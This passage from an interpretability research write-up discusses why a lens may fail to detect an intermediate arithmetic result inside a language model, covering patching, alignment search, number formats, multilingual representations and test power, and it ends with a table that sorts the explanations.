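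The months experiment suggests that a model can use partial rules and still represent the sum as a single value. Each group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum for only one period, which is a partial rule in much the same sense. But when researchers move the combined result to an addition prompt, the model writes 14, so the result behaves as one number. The patching results for 21 and 42 in Opus 4.5 are also evidence against a pure bag of heuristics, at least for that sum.

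Testing this explanation requires a way to search for the value without relying on tokens. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that swapping activations along them between two prompts changes the answer as if the chosen value had been swapped. A researcher could train such directions for the first sum on some pairs of numbers and test them on others. If swapping 21 for 30 made the model answer 67 on new pairs, the model would have formed the first sum. If the search failed at every layer but worked for the final answer, it would be more likely that the model uses partial rules, though the search might also have missed a value that was present.

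### The model hasn't done the sum yet

The value may also be absent because the researcher is reading the wrong positions. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can do the sum without combining the numbers before the last position, and the months study found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The number of months to add reaches the last token at layer 15. Up to the MLP in layer 18, researchers can swap the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Right after that MLP, success for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the result starts to work. A lens applied only to earlier tokens would presumably miss the sum.

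Models sometimes retrieve or choose something before they need it, though. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before the text shows whether his sport is relevant. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model seven prompts to think of an item without revealing it yet. The item it later named was usually at or near the top of the J-lens while the model was still reading the prompt. A model may look up a familiar fact or choose an item early but leave a sum until it needs the result.

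The model doesn't need the result to complete the copying task, so it may ignore the instruction to calculate. If it gives the correct result when asked after the copied sentence, that is only weak evidence that it calculated while copying, because the expression is still in the prompt and the model can do the sum when the question comes.

A better version would block direct attention from the final answer position to the expression but still allow attention to the copied sentence. If the model still answered correctly, the copied tokens must contain the result, or at least the numbers needed to work it out. To find out which, the researcher could patch the copied tokens, replacing their hidden states with those from a trial that has a different expression but the same result. If the answer stayed the same, those tokens probably stored the result itself, since numbers from two different expressions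 would be unlikely to combine to give the right answer.

Researchers who can't access the hidden states can still test the model on hard sums with and without a copied sentence before the question. If copying the sentence first makes the answers more accurate, the model probably used the extra tokens for the calculation. If it makes no difference, the model may have ignored the sum or finished it without needing those tokens.

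A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to do the sum. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took hidden states from month questions the model had answered wrongly and inserted them into addition prompts, and the model then wrote the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

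The lens can also hint at whether the model has taken up the task. When the model silently computed 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" before any number. If these words appear but no number does, the model has probably registered the instruction, and the problem is in the calculation or in how the model stores the result. If the words are missing too, a clearer instruction is the first thing to try.

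### The scoring misses a real signal

Sometimes the lens shows the number in a form that the scoring rule doesn't accept, such as "seven" when the rule accepts only numerals. Accepting words may even help in models that split numerals into digits, since "twelve" can be a single token where 12 isn't. Levy and Geva found signs that digit probes trained only on numerals also work on numbers written as words, which suggests that the two forms share much of their representation inside the model.

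The number may also appear in another language. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for those English words with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". So a model can work in one language while reading and writing in another.

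A readout from Qwen could stay at chance if the scoring counts only digits, because a 7 might appear as the Chinese character for seven. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, and Nanda suspects that Chinese models represent ideas in a mix of Chinese and English. His team found Chinese phrases for "what does this mean" in Qwen's readouts while the model was processing ambiguous English sentences. Researchers can check for this by rescoring the same readouts, accepting number words and Chinese numerals for both the true and the shuffled answers.

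Finally, the test may include too few problems to detect a real effect, and the explanations above can greatly increase the number needed. Suppose that a model has tokens only for single digits and that one problem in ten has a one-digit result. If the lens is right on 40% of those problems and stays at the 10% base rate on the rest, its overall hit rate is only 13%. A researcher who scored the one-digit problems separately would need about ten of them for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 670 problems if all were scored together.

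### Telling the explanations apart

For an ordinary sum, a patch works if changing the hidden value changes the answer in the expected way. In the copying task, the researcher has to patch the copied tokens and then ask for the result. Some explanations predict the same outcome for the probe, the patch and the question, so the last column gives a further check to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Probe | Patch | Asking for the result | Further check |
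|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number has no token | Finds the number | Changes the answer | Correct | The lens finds one-digit results but not longer ones |
| The model uses a circular or wave code | Circular or wave probes find the number | Changing the waves works, but swapping token directions doesn't | Correct | The lens fails even when the number has a token |
| The model combines partial rules | Finds the last digit or rough size, but may do the sum itself | Swapping the whole intermediate value fails at every layer | Correct | A swap of the final answer still works |
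| The model waits until the answer position | Finds the result only at the answer position | Works only at the answer position | Correct while the model can read the expression | A clearer instruction makes no difference |
| The model ignores the silent task | Finds no result in the copied sentence | Has no effect at the copied tokens | Correct while the model can read the expression | A clearer instruction makes the result appear |
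| The number appears as a word or in another language | Finds the number | Changes the answer | Correct | The hit rate beats the shuffles once the rule accepts other forms |
| The test is too small | Finds the number, given enough training examples | Changes the answer | Correct | The hit rate beats the shuffles with more problems |
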